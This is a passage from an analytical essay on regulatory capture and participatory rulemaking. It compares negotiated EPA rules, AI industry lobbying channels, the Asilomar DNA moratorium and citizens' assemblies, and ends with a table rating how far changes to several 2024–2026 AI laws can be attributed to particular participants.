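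Coglianese (1997), in *Assessing Consensus*, traced all 67 such negotiations that agencies had announced by the end of 1996. Of these, 35 had produced final rules, agencies had abandoned 13, and 19 were still under way. The 12 negotiated rules that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had finished took 2.8 years on average, compared with 3.0 years for a larger group of its important rules. Even if the agency had finished its three remaining negotiations that December, the average would have risen to 3.1 years. Negotiation therefore saved little or no time, and it took more of the staff's attention.

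Opponents challenged six of the EPA's 12 negotiated rules in court, a higher rate than Coglianese found for the agency's rules overall. If we treat these rules as a sample of what negotiation produces, the sample is small, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from 21 to 79 per cent. The result is hard to reconcile with a government report's claim that negotiation had cut the rate of challenges from 80 per cent to 20, though it can't show that negotiation causes lawsuits.

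Some of the lawsuits came from people who had no seat in the negotiations. In 1991 a power company and environmental groups agreed to cut sulphur emissions from a plant near the Grand Canyon by 90 per cent. An Arizona water district and four irrigation districts that bought electricity from the plant then sued and lost. Fuel transporters who had no representative on another committee sued over a rule that made them liable for substandard petrol. But the oil industry's trade association challenged the same rule even though it had a seat. A broader committee might have prevented some of the lawsuits, but not all.

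Philip Harter, a supporter of negotiated rulemaking, called Coglianese's analysis of the time savings fundamentally flawed. Negotiation may also have benefits that Coglianese did not set out to measure, such as better information or greater satisfaction. The early evidence on satisfaction was inconclusive. In interviews by other researchers, 85 per cent of participants in negotiated EPA rules and 76 per cent of those in ordinary ones thought the benefits of taking part at least equalled the costs. The difference was not statistically significant.

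These results matter for AI because Amodei and others want companies and governments to agree on standards before a law is ready. Even if leading companies accept those standards, open-weight developers, cloud providers or the leading companies themselves may still sue over them.

### How AI companies influence policy

Most lobbying on AI leaves no draft to compare, so researchers have interviewed people who observe it. Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with policy experts in January and February 2024 for their paper *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, published that year. The experts came from government, universities and civil society. The researchers did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time.

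| Channel of influence | Interviews that identified it, out of 17 |
|---|---:|
| Agenda-setting, or shaping which problems officials consider | 15 |
| Direct advocacy | 13 |
| Influence over academics | 10 |
| Managing the information officials receive | 9 |
| High status among officials | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

The table shows how many experts noticed each channel, not how well it works. The interviewer also showed them a list of channels, which may have prompted some answers. Still, more experts noticed agenda-setting than any other channel, which is a reason to be careful about relying on drafts. If a company keeps a subject off the agenda, the drafts won't contain a deleted clause that shows it.

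Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. They worried more about weak rules, or none, than about strict rules that keep competitors out. For example, they described attempts to widen the open-source exemption in the EU's AI Act and to raise its compute threshold so that fewer models would count as advanced. Sacks and other critics of Anthropic mostly warn about strict rules that keep competitors out. Both kinds of capture are possible, but the industry more often asks for less regulation.

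In 2026, researchers at four universities used news coverage of major AI events to map how the industry influences AI laws and oversight. University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* reports that they identified 27 established patterns of corporate capture. The project's page, AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, mentions political donations and officials who own shares in companies they regulate. News coverage helps identify these methods but is a poor measure of how often they are used, because journalists don't hear about every private phone call.

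*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that lawmakers who rush to regulate AI risk regulatory capture because they turn to the dominant companies for expertise. The comments Tran and colleagues studied suggest this dependence is partly avoidable, since universities and civil-society groups already offer agencies plenty of research, although these groups have no data on unreleased models.

### The moratorium on recombinant DNA

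In July 1974, eleven American scientists led by Paul Berg of Stanford asked colleagues around the world to postpone some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried about giving bacteria certain genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and about inserting DNA from animal viruses, including ones that cause cancer. Nobody could enforce the request, but laboratories appear to have complied.

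About 140 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide what should replace the moratorium. Most were molecular biologists. A few lawyers and more than a dozen journalists also came, but the public had no formal role. The organisers kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda to concentrate on laboratory safety.

The scientists agreed that most experiments could resume, with precautions that depended on the estimated danger, such as sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. They thought a few experiments should still wait. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, issued detailed guidelines. Institutions that broke them could lose their grants, but private companies did not have to follow them. The NIH began relaxing the guidelines in 1978 as experience with the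 technique grew.

In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier recombinant DNA experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology while a panel of local residents studied them. The panel heard from scientists on both sides and, in early 1977, recommended letting the work go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with some extra safeguards. The city then passed a law that also covered private companies.

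Ordinary residents thus nearly agreed with the scientists on how strict the rules should be, but the city's rules covered more laboratories and had the force of law. The comparison is imperfect because the residents started from a text that experts had written, which gave the experts the drafter's advantage that Romer and Rosenthal described.

Asilomar resembles the present debate in that people inside the field raised the alarm before a disaster and asked for a pause in specified work instead of an end to all research. The moratorium lasted about seven months, so it is a better precedent for a pause or a waiting period than for a ban on superintelligence.

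But the biologists had advantages that AI developers lack. Most depended on public grants, and few had a financial interest in the technique, since Genentech, the first large biotechnology company, was founded only in 1976. Scientists who waited risked losing a discovery to a rival, but AI companies may lose customers and billions of dollars of investment. Biologists could also weaken the bacteria they worked with, whereas nobody has an equally accepted way to make a powerful AI model harmless if it escapes. Governments could copy the NIH's use of grants by attaching safety conditions to AI contracts or access to public computing power, but this would have less effect on companies that need neither.

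### What happened to citizens' recommendations

Ireland had the best-known success. A citizens' assembly of 99 members considered the country's near-total ban on abortion, and in April 2017, 64 per cent of them voted to allow abortion for any reason. A parliamentary committee narrowed this to the first 12 weeks of pregnancy. In May 2018, 66 per cent of voters agreed to remove the constitutional ban, and parliament then passed a law with the 12-week limit.

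The assembly probably affected both the rule and its acceptance. It went further than many leading politicians had been willing to go, and its members heard both sides before voting. But opinion had been moving towards reform for years, and the government had called the assembly because it was already under pressure to act. Ireland might have changed the law anyway, but perhaps later or to a lesser extent.

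An assembly in British Columbia, Canada, failed to change the province's electoral system. Its 160 members spent most of 2004 studying it and recommended a more proportional system by 146 votes to 7. In a referendum in May 2005, 57.7 per cent of voters supported the plan, but the government had required 60 per cent. In a second referendum four years later, only 39 per cent supported it.

France's climate convention had a mixed result. President Macron promised to pass on its 150 members' proposals "without a filter", but rejected three of the 149 they made. Parliament weakened others. The members wanted to end domestic flights where a train took less than four hours, but the 2021 law set the limit at two and a half. When the members met again in February 2021, they gave the government 3.3 out of 10 for its use of their work. An assembly can therefore make people less satisfied with a law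 if politicians promise more than they deliver.

These assemblies differed in subject and country, so we can't attribute their results to procedure alone. But in each case politicians or voters kept the power to decide. Landemore's proposed global assembly would face the same difficulty on a larger scale.

### The test applied to AI rules

The people in a negotiation can affect a rule's strictness, scope (which companies and risks it covers), enforcement, or public acceptance. The table applies the causal part of Carpenter and Moss's test to the main AI cases. "Strong" means a known request or decision came before a visible change in the text. "Moderate" means the change matches what a participant wanted, but the record has a gap or another cause is plausible. "Weak" means the rule might well have come out the same without that participant.

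| Case | Main participants | Change in the rule | Kind of effect | Strength of attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, May to June 2026 | Officials, Sacks, technology executives | Longest period of early government access cut from 90 days to 30 | Strictness | Moderate. Sacks and companies wanted less time, but nobody has said who chose 30 days |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Six companies, White House officials | No earlier draft is public. The final text has no speed limit or penalties | Strictness and enforcement | Weak. Zuckerberg probably drafted it, but other companies could also have refused stricter terms |
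| FRONTIER Act, June to July 2026 | Legislators, companies, unions, researchers, consumer groups | Would override fewer state laws | Scope | Moderate. Unions and consumer groups had objected, but the sponsors credit no specific group |
| California SB 1047, 2024 | Legislators, Anthropic, other companies | No new state division, no perjury penalty, fewer lawsuits before harm | Enforcement | Strong. Anthropic had asked for several of the changes |
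| California SB 53, 2025 | Legislators, outside experts, companies | Audits removed, and heaviest duties limited to larger companies | Enforcement and scope | Moderate on audits, which companies had fought before. Weak on the revenue limit |
| New York RAISE Act, 2025 to 2026 | Governor, legislative leaders, industry lobbyists | Ban on releasing dangerous models removed, and fines cut | Strictness and enforcement | Strong for the governor, moderate for the companies |
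| EU code, discrimination | Independent experts, Google, Microsoft, members of parliament | Assessment became optional, then the final code partly restored it | Scope | Moderate. Both companies asked for the first change, and members of parliament objected to it |
| EU code, outside evaluation | Independent experts, companies | Became compulsory before release, with exceptions | Strictness | Moderate. The experts kept it despite resistance from companies |
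| Delay to the EU AI Act's high-risk duties | European companies, national governments, European Parliament | Duties start 12 to 16 months later | Enforcement | Weak for the companies, because powerful governments also wanted a delay |

We can't learn much about public acceptance from these cases. Polls show that Americans distrust AI companies, but not whether they would accept the same rule more readily if someone else had written it. A pollster could find out by describing the same waiting period to everyone, but telling a random half that companies drafted it and the other half that an independent panel did.

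Proving capture would also require showing harm to the public interest. Cutting the access period from 90 days does little harm if officials can find a model's dangers in 30 days, but a great deal if they need 60. Nobody has published the evidence needed to tell how long they need.

The New York case comes closest to meeting the full test. Carpenter and Moss accept that repeated decisions by elected representatives can measure the public interest. Both chambers of the state legislature had voted for the stricter law, which companies then lobbied the governor to weaken. But legislators also approved her amendments, and she may have just wanted to match California's law. If the state released the companies' written requests to her office, they would show which of the deleted provisions the companies had asked her to remove.
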